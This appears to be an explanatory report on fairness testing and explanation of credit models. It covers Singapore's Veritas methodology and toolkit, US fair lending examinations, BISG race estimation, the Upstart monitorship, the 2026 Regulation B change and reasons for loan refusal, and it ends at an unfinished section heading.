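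Even under one definition of fairness, the bank can reach different conclusions depending on how it compares the groups. Among people who would repay, it refuses 20% in group A and 25% in group B. Group B's refusal rate is 25% higher than group A's, although the approval rates for the same people, 80% and 75%, look close. PartnerRe, another reinsurer, warns that results can depend on whether a firm compares acceptances or declines. If the bank counted people instead of calculating rates, group A would do slightly worse, because the bank wrongly refuses 160 people in group A and 150 in group B.

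All these measures also treat every refusal as equally bad. McCalman points out that losing a credit card is a nuisance for a wealthy customer and can be devastating for someone who is short of money. A bank could give more weight to refusals of poorer applicants, but no formula can determine how much more, so the bank would have to decide.

### Applicants who never got a loan

The table includes how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. No real bank has these numbers, because a lender learns whether people repay by lending to them. The invented bank would know that 640 of its 700 borrowers in group A and 450 of its 525 in group B repaid, but it would have no repayment records for the 300 people it refused in group A and the 475 it refused in group B.

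Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, but demographic parity doesn't. If none of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the bank approved 100% of that group's good borrowers. If all of them would have, it approved only 49%. For group A the range is 68% to 100%. The bank's records are therefore consistent with a model that is badly unfair to group B and with one that favours it.

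Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference, which *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) presents as a way to improve access to credit by adding data from refused applications to models. For example, a lender can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from the behaviour of similar borrowers. This works if the applicants and borrowers really are similar. But if the model underrates group B, an estimate based on the same model will probably underrate the people it refused as well, which hides the bias. Suppose it predicts that only 50 of the 475 refused applicants in group B would have repaid, when 150 would have. The bank then calculates that it approved 450 of 500 good borrowers in group B, or 90%, and concludes that group B does better than group A.

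A more reliable method is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If the bank lent to 100 of the 475, about 32 would repay and 68 would default. This would give the bank a decent estimate, but the defaults would be expensive, and some of the 68 would end up in debt they couldn't manage. Small loans would reduce both the bank's losses and the borrowers' debts. The bank could also look up whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid, though this wouldn't cover people whom every lender refused.

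An assessor who sees an equal opportunity value of 0.94 in a fairness report should therefore ask where the bank got its figure for people who would repay. If the bank counted only its own borrowers, the calculation is meaningless, because the bank approved all of them.

### The published cases

Fairness assessments of real systems are hard to publish. McCalman explains that they reveal a system's aims, its performance and the bank's customer profiles, which could help competitors and may fall under privacy law. The team therefore used synthetic (computer-generated) data and open data for the first two cases, which cover credit scoring and marketing. Banks in the team assessed similar real systems internally to make sure the published cases were realistic.

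The marketing case concerned a model that picks people to contact about an unsecured personal loan. The team started from the principle that if marketing leads someone to take a product they would not otherwise have taken, the marketing system is partly responsible for what follows. One measure was therefore how much the campaign raised the default rate above that of customers who came to the bank on their own, overall and for groups at risk.

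Here too, the bank can't observe whether a customer who took the loan after a call would have taken it anyway. But it can find out fairly cheaply by choosing some people at random and not calling them, whereas credit scoring has no such easy remedy.

Foreign nationals were the group of most concern, because banks had approved fewer of their loan applications in the past. According to CNPLaw's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (2021), the team in the HSBC case found that a model trained on this history could disadvantage them further, and that adjusting the threshold for them could reduce the bias. The team also found that leaving nationality out of the model would increase the rate at which the bank rejected their applications. This could happen, for example, if the model invited foreign nationals who looked like good prospects on paper and the lending department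 then turned them down. The team concluded that it could justify using nationality.

In this case, a model that didn't know which group anyone belonged to would have been worse for the group it was meant to protect. This result is useful because many people first think of a fair model as one without that information. For monitoring, HSBC suggested an analysis before each campaign to catch large shifts, checks during the campaign and a review of the results by senior managers.

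The insurance case, from 2022, gives more detail about its pass mark. Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a model to decide which existing customers to offer life insurance with fewer health questions than usual. The data were synthetic. The insurer was concerned about customers who qualified but did not get the offer, and it decided that the rate of these errors should not differ by more than 20% between groups. It compared groups by ethnicity and gender.

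The model passed the fairness test for ethnicity but failed it for gender, as men were more likely than women to miss out at a similar level of risk. To correct this, the insurer set a different score threshold for each gender, which brought the ratio within the limit. Baldassarre reports that the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people who qualify and people who don't, fell slightly but stayed above the required minimum.

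The 20% limit came from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring that compares the share of each group an employer selects. The insurer applied it to shares of errors, which can give a different result. In the loan example above, approval rates of 80% and 75% easily pass a four-fifths test, but the refusal rates for the same people are borderline, because group A's is 20% below group B's while group B's is 25% above group A's. The remedy also raises a question for Part D, since the insurer now uses gender to decide who gets an offer. It might well be able to justify this, but a man and a woman with identical scores could get different decisions.

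The consortium later added a case on a working product, in which Google applied the method to the detection of fraudulent payments on Google Pay in India, according to Caproasia's *Singapore MAS-Led Industry Consortium with 31 Institutions Releases Open-Source Toolkit* (2023). The lending, marketing and insurance cases still mainly show that the method can produce an answer, and are weak evidence about how fair any bank's models are. Research on real loans is possible. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) used seven real credit data sets to compare methods for making models fairer, and judged each method by its profit and by several fairness measures, including ones the method was not designed to improve.

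### The toolkit and its users

In February 2022, MAS announced that the consortium had released free software for the calculations, along with five white papers. The second version, released in June 2023, also covered ethics, accountability and transparency.

The *Veritas Toolkit* download page on PyPI describes how the software works. The user loads the model, its predictions, the true outcomes and the groups to compare. The software calculates performance and fairness measures, shows how much accuracy the bank would give up for more fairness, and identifies the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups. It can also try to reduce the gap, for instance by giving some training records more weight or by changing thresholds. Finally, it saves the results in a single file.

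The user also sets the pass mark, which is 80 in the page's credit example, and can choose the main fairness measure or let the software pick one. The software also needs true outcomes, which a bank testing a credit model has only for its borrowers. If the bank estimates outcomes for other applicants, the software treats the estimates as actual outcomes.

iTnews Asia's *OCBC tweaks MAS-led Veritas project's open-source toolkit* reports that data scientists at OCBC, another Singapore bank, adapted the toolkit to their own systems and made it at least ten times faster. For a data set of ten million rows, the time fell from about 100 minutes to ten. OCBC then gave the improved code back to the project. Its head of data science, Andrea Pisoni, explained that developers try many versions of a model and want to know how fair each one is, but won't check them all if every test takes hours.

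A team that can run every measure in ten minutes can also keep trying measures until the model passes one, a drawback of speed that Pisoni did not mention. The best protection is to commit to a measure in writing before anyone sees the results. McCalman's advice to make the claim at design time would achieve this if banks followed it.

The number of other banks using Veritas is unclear. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes Toolkit for Responsible Use of AI in Financial Sector* reports that four banks helped test the second version and that seven firms tried fitting the method into their own governance. finews.asia's *MAS Releases AI Toolkit* names the seven as BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB. These are large firms that had joined the consortium, so they are weak evidence of what a small lender would do. MAS has worked with the software companies IBM and SAS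 to build the toolkit into their products, which could bring it to banks that would not otherwise download it.

Waystone's *Regulatory Updates June 2022* (2022) notes that MAS reviewed how selected firms applied the fairness principles that year, covering both their policies and their AI uses. DataGuidance's *Singapore* says MAS recommended matching the effort to how much each model matters. In its 2024 review, MAS found that most of the banks formally assessed whether AI could systematically disadvantage particular groups, at least for uses with a significant impact on individuals. They typically documented their measures, thresholds, results and reasons for using protected attributes. MAS mentioned the Veritas toolkit as one source of such measures. The review is good evidence that large banks in Singapore test for fairness, but not that they mostly use the Veritas method.

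### Objections to the method

No bank has to use Veritas, so a bank with an unfair model can skip the assessment. McCalman acknowledged that it was voluntary but hoped it would become common practice. MAS's 2025 draft guidelines on AI risk later listed fairness among the controls that firms should apply in proportion to risk, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes. The final guidelines are not binding, but they put pressure on banks to test for fairness. A bank can still choose an easier method than Veritas.

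Self-assessment is a more serious problem. The designers chose it because the owners know the system best and much of the information is confidential. But an assessor who has only the owners' answers has no access beyond documents. If she also gets the records, she can use the open-source software to run the same code on the same applicants and check whether she gets the same numbers. This would be much harder if each bank had written its own software. An examiner could run the same check.

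Veritas sets no pass mark because its designers see fairness as a contested idea. McCalman compares quotas for women with hiding applicants' gender from the employer. Both approaches to fair hiring have reasonable supporters, and they lead to different hires. This is a convincing argument against a single measure for every AI system in finance, but a much less convincing argument against one for a single product. Personal loans are similar enough from bank to bank that MAS could ask every lender for approval rates by group, plus its best estimate of those rates among people who would repay, without setting any limit. Banks could no longer choose which figure to show, though they could still defend different results.

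A statistical test can supply part of a pass mark, but someone still has to decide how big a gap is acceptable. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) proposes a formal test of whether a model is fair and a way to find the factors behind an unfair result. Such a test shows whether a gap could easily be due to chance. In the loan example, if the bank treated good borrowers in both groups alike, a gap as large as the one between 80% and 75% would arise only about 3% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants, it would arise about half the time. A small lender could therefore pass with the same gap that a large one fails with, and a very large lender could fail over a difference too small to matter.

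Even a large gap between groups may not mean the model is biased. PartnerRe notes that group measures make it hard to tell a real difference in risk from bias, and that the choice of cut-off can change the conclusion. Under Veritas, firms address this by giving a justification, so the outcome depends heavily on how sceptical the assessor is.

Missing data limits the method, however good the assessors are. A bank that never asks about ethnicity can't compare approval rates by ethnicity. Privacy rules often discourage banks from asking, and Swiss Re says the conflict between collecting little data and testing for fairness is one of the matters regulators should clarify. US lenders sometimes estimate race from names and addresses. Banks may also look for unfairness only where they already have data. The banks in MAS's 2024 review generally checked whether a model used protected attributes, or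 in some cases close substitutes for them, and defined the groups at risk on that basis. Applied strictly, this approach would overlook foreign nationals when a marketing model left out nationality, although the HSBC case found that such a model would treat them worse.

### When the model writes text

A bank might use a language model to summarise loan files for a credit officer, who reads the summary and makes the decision. Part A still works, and matters more than before. The bank has to describe this use and how it could cause harm, for example if a summary mentions a missed payment but leaves out the hospital stay that caused it.

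The bank can carry out only some of Part B. It can check its own files and the instructions it gives the model, but it usually can't examine the supplier's training data, where much of any bias would come from.

Part C needs the most change because the fairness formulas count yes-or-no decisions, not summaries. The bank could apply them to the officer's decisions, which matter most to applicants, but it would not know whether a gap between groups came from the officer or the summaries. To test the summaries themselves, someone has to define what counts as an error and check for it. MAS found that most banks in its 2024 review gathered test data from their own business, for example to compare AI answers to customers with answers from in-house experts. A bank could break down the results of a similar comparison by customer group.

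Checking summaries against the original files takes a lot of staff time. Suppose staff check 200 summaries from each group, spending 15 minutes on each summary, and find a serious omission in 10 from group A and 18 from group B. The check takes 100 hours, and a difference at least that large would still arise by chance more than one time in ten. Matched-pair tests, which change only a detail such as the applicant's name, can find some kinds of bias with less reading.

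Part D means something different for a language model than for a credit model. A credit model has a list of inputs, so the bank can delete nationality from the list and retrain the model. A language model that summarises loan files may infer nationality from the names, schools and addresses in them, even if no one wants it to. The bank can't retrain the supplier's model, but it can black out these details and see whether the summaries change.

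A bank that rents a language model still has to carry out Part E, but it has more to monitor. With its own credit model, it mainly watches for changes in applicants and in how they repay. When it rents a language model, it also has to repeat the fairness test whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the supplier doesn't announce the change.

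## How routine inspection shapes fairness testing in United States lenders

Veritas is voluntary, but lenders in the United States have less choice about testing for fairness. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing loans. Supervisors have also routinely examined lenders for discrimination.

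*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes the lenders' resulting programmes as probably the longest-running case of algorithmic fairness in practice. The researchers interviewed 35 people for up to an hour each: 11 engineers, 10 vendors and other third parties, 7 lawyers and 7 regulators. They approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals, so the sample may lean towards those who take the work seriously. It includes nobody from smaller lenders or state agencies, and participants may have flattered their employers. The study is good evidence of how large lenders organise the work and what their staff think drives it, but not of how much discrimination it prevents, because the researchers did not measure lending outcomes.

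US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means deciding by a protected characteristic or a close stand-in for it, from disparate impact. Lawyers test for disparate impact by asking whether the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need and, if so, whether another model could serve that need with a smaller gap between groups. Such a model is called a less discriminatory alternative. A gap is not illegal by itself, and much of the argument inside lenders is about whether an alternative is good enough.

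### Measuring the gap

Almost all participants at regulated lenders described a required testing procedure. It commonly starts with a risk rating, which depends largely on how directly the model affects customers. A model used to approve or price loans gets the full set of tests.

Staff then review each input. Some lenders keep a red list of banned inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis, and a green list of inputs with a clear link to credit. They also test whether an input closely tracks a protected characteristic, as a home address might in a segregated city.

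For the riskiest models, staff next measure the gaps between groups, often with these two formulas:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

standardised mean difference = (average for the protected group − average for the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation across all applicants

The ratio suits yes-or-no decisions. The invented bank that approved 52.5% of one group and 70% of another has a ratio of 0.75. The standardised difference suits quantities such as interest rates. If Black borrowers pay 21% on average, white borrowers pay 19.5% and the standard deviation is 6 points, the standardised difference is 0.25.

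Many lenders look for an alternative model if the ratio is below 0.90 or the difference is above 0.30, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a report by a civil rights law firm. The gap must also be too large to be due to chance. The firm ignored applicants' credit histories when it measured gaps, because adjusting for the usual credit criteria would assume that no fairer criteria exist.

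A threshold can also make it easier to adopt a fairer model. In the firm's hypothetical case, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that rejects any model that lowers a group's ratio could not adopt this alternative, but a lender with a threshold of 0.90 could.

A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution instead compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates. If the model doesn't widen the difference between groups, the institution considers it low-risk. But a lender can still refuse many people in a group who would have repaid, even if its model predicts the group's average default rate correctly.

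### Estimating race from names and addresses

Outside mortgages, lenders usually don't know applicants' race. They estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so her estimated chance of being Black is 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 0.6), or about 73%. Some lenders would then count her as 73% of a Black applicant and 27% of a white one. Others assign applicants to a group only if their estimated chance of belonging to it is above a cut-off such as 80%,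 so they would leave her out.

BISG will often be wrong about individuals, such as a Black applicant with a common English surname in a mostly white suburb. Even if its probabilities are right on average, they can hide much of a gap in approval rates. Suppose half the applicants each have an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white, and the other half have the reverse. The lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white ones, whatever their names and addresses, so the true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.71. If the lender weights applicants by their probabilities, it calculates approval rates of about 56% and 64%, and a ratio of 0.89. With a pass mark of 0.80, it would pass a test it should fail.

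Relman Colfax did not test for disparate impact on American Indian, Alaskan Native or multiracial applicants, because BISG estimates for them are too unreliable. BISG doesn't cover disability. The method spread partly because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces ECOA and writes the rules under it, published a paper on it in 2014. Black and colleagues observe that the acceptance of BISG gave lenders a reason not to ask customers for their race, though asking would have been more accurate.

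### Weak and strong searches

If a lender finds a large gap, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants described a method called drop-one. Staff remove one input, retrain the model, record its accuracy and the gap, then put the input back and remove the next. With 50 inputs, this yields 50 alternatives.

Drop-one testing, which removes one input at a time, can work for a simple scorecard, but in a machine-learning model the remaining inputs may make up for the missing one. If staff remove part-time work, the model may pick up much the same information from income and employer. Two inputs may also cause a gap only in combination. Fifty inputs have more than a quadrillion possible combinations (2⁵⁰), so nobody can try them all, but a computer can search them far more effectively than staff can by dropping one input at a time.

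A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, kept those that performed within 1 to 2% of the original, and chose the one with the smallest gap between demographic groups. The legal department at one engineer's firm accepted this approach because the search used demographic data only to compare models after training. Another engineer's firm used neural networks to reduce the bias, and the engineer found this far more effective than the drop-one method.

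Many lenders avoid such methods because they fear that any use of race in building a model could count as disparate treatment. They often keep the data, and even the test results, from the people who build the model. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but didn't see the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another lender lets its modellers run an automatic bias estimate but limits how often, in case they use it to work out applicants' race.

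Lenders also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and some accept no loss at all. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score was meaningful. Another objected that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5% before they retrain it, yet reject a smaller loss for the sake of fairness. The decline they allow before retraining shows roughly how large a loss they can tolerate, although they accept it partly to save the cost of retraining.

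The business side makes the final decision about which model to use, and an executive can reject an alternative as too expensive. Staff then often write a memo justifying the choice to the supervisor. It describes the model, its inputs, its performance, the tests, any workable alternatives and the reasons for not using them. An examiner can tell from the memo whether the lender reports a search for alternatives. She needs the full list of candidate models, with the accuracy and the gap between groups for each, to judge how good the search was.

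### Why examinations matter more than lawsuits

ECOA lets customers sue, but participants thought examinations did more to shape their work. One lawyer said that "we go through fair lending exams all the time" and that the institution documented its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. Examiners will probably return and ask for those records, even if no customer ever sues.

Examiners also influence what lenders leave untested. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other groups, because firms believed this satisfied regulators. Another participant saw no regular bias testing in insurance and expected none unless the law required it.

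This evidence is limited because people who prepare for examinations every year will naturally think about them more than about rare lawsuits. Examinations and lawsuits are also hard to separate, because an examination can lead to formal enforcement. One lawyer's team used news of settlements to persuade colleagues to raise their standards. Examiners probably influenced lenders partly because the lenders believed a court might agree with the examiners.

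Supervisors told lenders to test their models and search for alternatives, but gave no figure for an acceptable gap or loss of accuracy. Some firms used this freedom to develop stronger searches, which a fixed list of approved methods might have discouraged. Others did as little as they could. One lawyer's firm often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them as common practice. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search. Several participants wanted the CFPB to set a number. A single maximum gap would be hard to justify for every product, but a minimum standard for the search would still leave room for better methods.

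### The Upstart monitorship

Because examinations are confidential, one of the most detailed public records of fair lending tests on a working model comes from a private agreement. Upstart runs a platform that uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans for banks and other lenders. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could penalise graduates of historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed this. That December Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement let the monitor choose the tests after consulting all three parties (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

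Upstart gave the monitor its list of inputs and data on borrowers and applicants. The monitor's team built a copy of the core model to experiment on, and could retrain promising alternatives in Upstart's own systems. This amounted to record access, query access and a good deal of internal access, which is far more than a memo provides. But the team relied on Upstart's estimates of applicants' race, and could not tell whether harmless-looking inputs combined inside the model to act as a proxy for race. It also wasn't known how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

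In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no good evidence that any single input was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. Gaps in interest rates stayed below its threshold. However, the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, so the monitor searched for alternative models and concentrated on two, Model 2 and Model 4.

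| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Increase in accepted loan offers | 3.7% | 10.5% |
| Fall in expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% | 12.2% |

Both models narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. The profit figures are based on the assumption that Upstart's own predictions were exactly right, but the monitor found that those predictions overstated defaults.

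The monitor thought Model 2 was probably good enough and Model 4 was not. Upstart rejected the reasoning. Both sides started from the same kind of test, which splits past borrowers into groups, trains the model on all but one group and measures the error on the one left out, then repeats this for each group. An invented example with five groups shows where they parted:

| Test group | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
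|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 506 | 6 |
| 3 | 520 | 525 | 5 |
| 4 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| 5 | 510 | 516 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The monitor measured the uncertainty in the existing model's average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the five results divided by the square root of five, or about 7 points here. The alternative's average of 505 is within 7 points of the existing model's 500, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart looked at the difference between the two models on each group. The alternative did worse on all five, so Upstart would reject it.

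Upstart's method is better at detecting which model is more accurate, because a difficult group of borrowers raises both models' errors and its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But the method doesn't measure whether the loss of accuracy matters. Upstart replied that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy.

The monitor's rule is also flawed because the margin shrinks as the lender adds test groups. The margin was 10 points with five groups and would have been about 5 points with fifteen, which the monitor considered too narrow. Model 2 would have passed either way, but only barely with fifteen groups. A limit based on money, or on the loss a lender accepts before retraining, would not depend on the number of groups.

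The monitor also compared two simplified models on later loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five groups of later loans. This suggests that small differences in testing may largely disappear in use. But this was only one experiment, and the team had used some of the later data to choose the fairer model's inputs.

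Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended applying its own method to future versions instead of adopting Model 2. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart refused the rule on accuracy but adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and better testing before every update. The monitor warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its tests could become "window-dressing". Upstart claimed that its own approach could reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

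The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on that point. Better access had narrowed a vague dispute to a few points of error. Only a court or a supervisor could have settled it, and neither had said how much accuracy a lender must give up.

### The change to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the binding rule that implements ECOA. The change took effect on 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) explains that the new text states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The ban on disparate treatment remains.

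Lenders therefore still have to check whether any of their inputs stand in for race. But the regulation under ECOA no longer gives federal examiners a basis for demanding an adverse impact ratio, a search for alternatives or a memo.

The CFPB argues that the statute's wording does not authorise disparate-impact liability (KPMG, *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability*). Supporters add that the old approach stretched the law and faulted lenders without showing that their practices caused the harm (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement*, 2026).

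Opponents of the CFPB's new rule point out that Regulation B had included the effects test since 1977, on the ground that Congress intended it. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections* argues that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently supported that reading for 50 years. A critic quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* noted that the CFPB admitted it often lacked the data to estimate the rule's costs and benefits.

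Two lawsuits challenge the rule. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists BLDS and SolasAI among the plaintiffs in the first. Both firms sell bias testing and could lose business, and BLDS had also worked on the Upstart monitorship. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in October.

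The CFPB can't change ECOA itself. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that ECOA covers disparate impact, though judges may now reconsider. The Fair Housing Act still applies to housing loans, and the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. For personal loans and credit cards, liability for disparate impact depends on how courts read ECOA and on state law.

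California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). In September, fourteen state attorneys general promised to continue enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The many lenders that keep race out of model building share this worry. The objection is weaker against a search that uses race only to compare finished models, because the chosen model treats applicants with the same inputs alike.

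States are a limited substitute for federal examiners. They can sue national banks but, under a 2009 Supreme Court ruling, can't examine them. Enforcement against those banks now depends more on lawsuits, which worried interviewees less than examinations did.

### Relying on examiners' discretion

Examinations began to change before the rule did. In 2025 the OCC deleted disparate impact from its fair lending handbook for examiners, according to Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*. The CFPB said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics, which Black and colleagues say essentially ended its review of potential disparate impact. Many lenders had tested for fairness mainly because examiners expected it, so they lost much of their reason to continue even before the regulation changed.

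Writing the expectations into a rule gives them limited protection. The CFPB took a little over five months to go from proposal to final rule, and reportedly received more than 64,000 comments. But it had to publish its reasons, and opponents could challenge them in court, whereas the public may not find out when examiners stop asking for a memo.

Publishing loan data would make fairness checks depend less on who runs the agencies. Mortgage lenders must already disclose information on individual loans, which lets outsiders look for gaps between groups. Upstart, the two advocacy organisations and the monitor recommended similar disclosure for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans. Researchers could then find a gap even if no examiner looked for one. To find out whether a fairer model was available, they would still need the kind of access Upstart gave its monitor.

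## Explaining a model's decisions

Fairness tests compare groups, so they don't show why a bank refused a particular applicant. Researchers have developed several ways to explain individual decisions by opaque models. Supervisors generally expect banks to be able to explain the models they use for important decisions, but what counts as a good explanation depends on who needs it.

### Three audiences

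A customer whose application is refused wants to know what counted against her and whether the bank had its facts right, and a few sentences about her application are enough to explain this. The bank's validator needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants, including unusual ones, because a model can be right about most people while relying on a pattern that will no longer hold next year. The supervisor needs enough information to judge whether the bank understands its own model, and may also want to examine individual decisions.

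Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements don't distinguish between these audiences. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, comes closer to doing so. It scrutinizes explainability more when a firm has to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself, and it checks whether the firm knows what drives the results and how they change under different conditions. The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners calls for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model is explainable enough for its intended use.

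Singapore's Veritas project has a voluntary transparency assessment that builds on the FEAT principles on transparency. It helps a firm decide how much explanation it needs internally and how much it should give to people outside.

### Reasons for refusal

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, people refused credit in the United States have had a right to be told why. Regulation B requires the lender to state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out the regulation's official interpretation, under which the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

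The interpretation doesn't prescribe one way of choosing the reasons. It gives two examples, both of which look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. One compares her points with the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other with the average among all applicants. The two can produce different notices, as with this invented applicant:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
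|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 20 | 5 | 28 | 13 |

A notice with two reasons would list income and credit history under the first method, and credit history and debts under the second. Both lists describe the same scorecard accurately. The first method is probably more useful to her, since she needs to reach the pass mark, not the average.

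The CFPB issued two circulars on how this duty applies to newer models. One, from 2022, confirmed that it applies in full to complex algorithms. The other, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate or too vague. According to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice, which covered 67 guidance documents, did not question the content of any of them. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the notice as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", although the agency should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

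Shanklin and colleagues note that the 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B kept lenders' duty to give reasons. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still give accurate reasons, but it has less official help in working out what that requires.

Colorado will go further than federal law from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). A customer who can see all the data can find an error even if the reasons the bank chose to give don't point to it. The state has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

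India's central bank also requires banks to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case where a credit-scoring firm had not adequately explained its assessment to a customer refused a phone contract worth ten euros a month. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports, the court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and how. Giving her the algorithm or a description of every calculation would not meet this requirement.

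### Models that people can read

The surest way to get an accurate explanation is to use a model that people can understand without a separate explanation. Anyone can follow an applicant's path through a small decision tree. But people can keep only about seven rules in mind at once, according to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, so a tree with hundreds of branches is readable only in principle.

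A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

risk score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(years in job)

Unlike a scorecard, a model that uses a curve for each input can let that input's effect change with its level. An extra $1,000 of income might change the result a great deal for someone earning $20,000 and hardly at all for someone earning $200,000. The bank can print one chart for each input, and together the charts show the whole model. The drawback is that the effect of one input can't depend on the value of another.

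Consider an invented model with a risk score between 0 and 1. The bank refuses anyone above 0.60. It compares a refused applicant with a reference applicant whom it would approve, and swaps their incomes and postcodes:

| Income | Postcode | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.50 |
| Applicant's | Reference | 0.62 |
| Reference | Applicant's | 0.54 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.80 |

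The applicant's income alone adds 0.12 to the reference score, and her postcode alone adds 0.04. An additive model that matched the first three rows would therefore score her at 0.66. This model scores her at 0.80 because a low income raises the score more in her postcode than elsewhere. The extra 0.14 comes from the interaction between the two inputs, which an additive model cannot represent.

Leaving out such joint effects reduces a model's accuracy more in some cases than in others. Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have argued that complex models do not always predict better than readable ones. A 2025 paper by Alonso-Robisco and others, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite, proposes restricting a model's internal logic during training to improve both its predictions and its readability.

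### Shapley values

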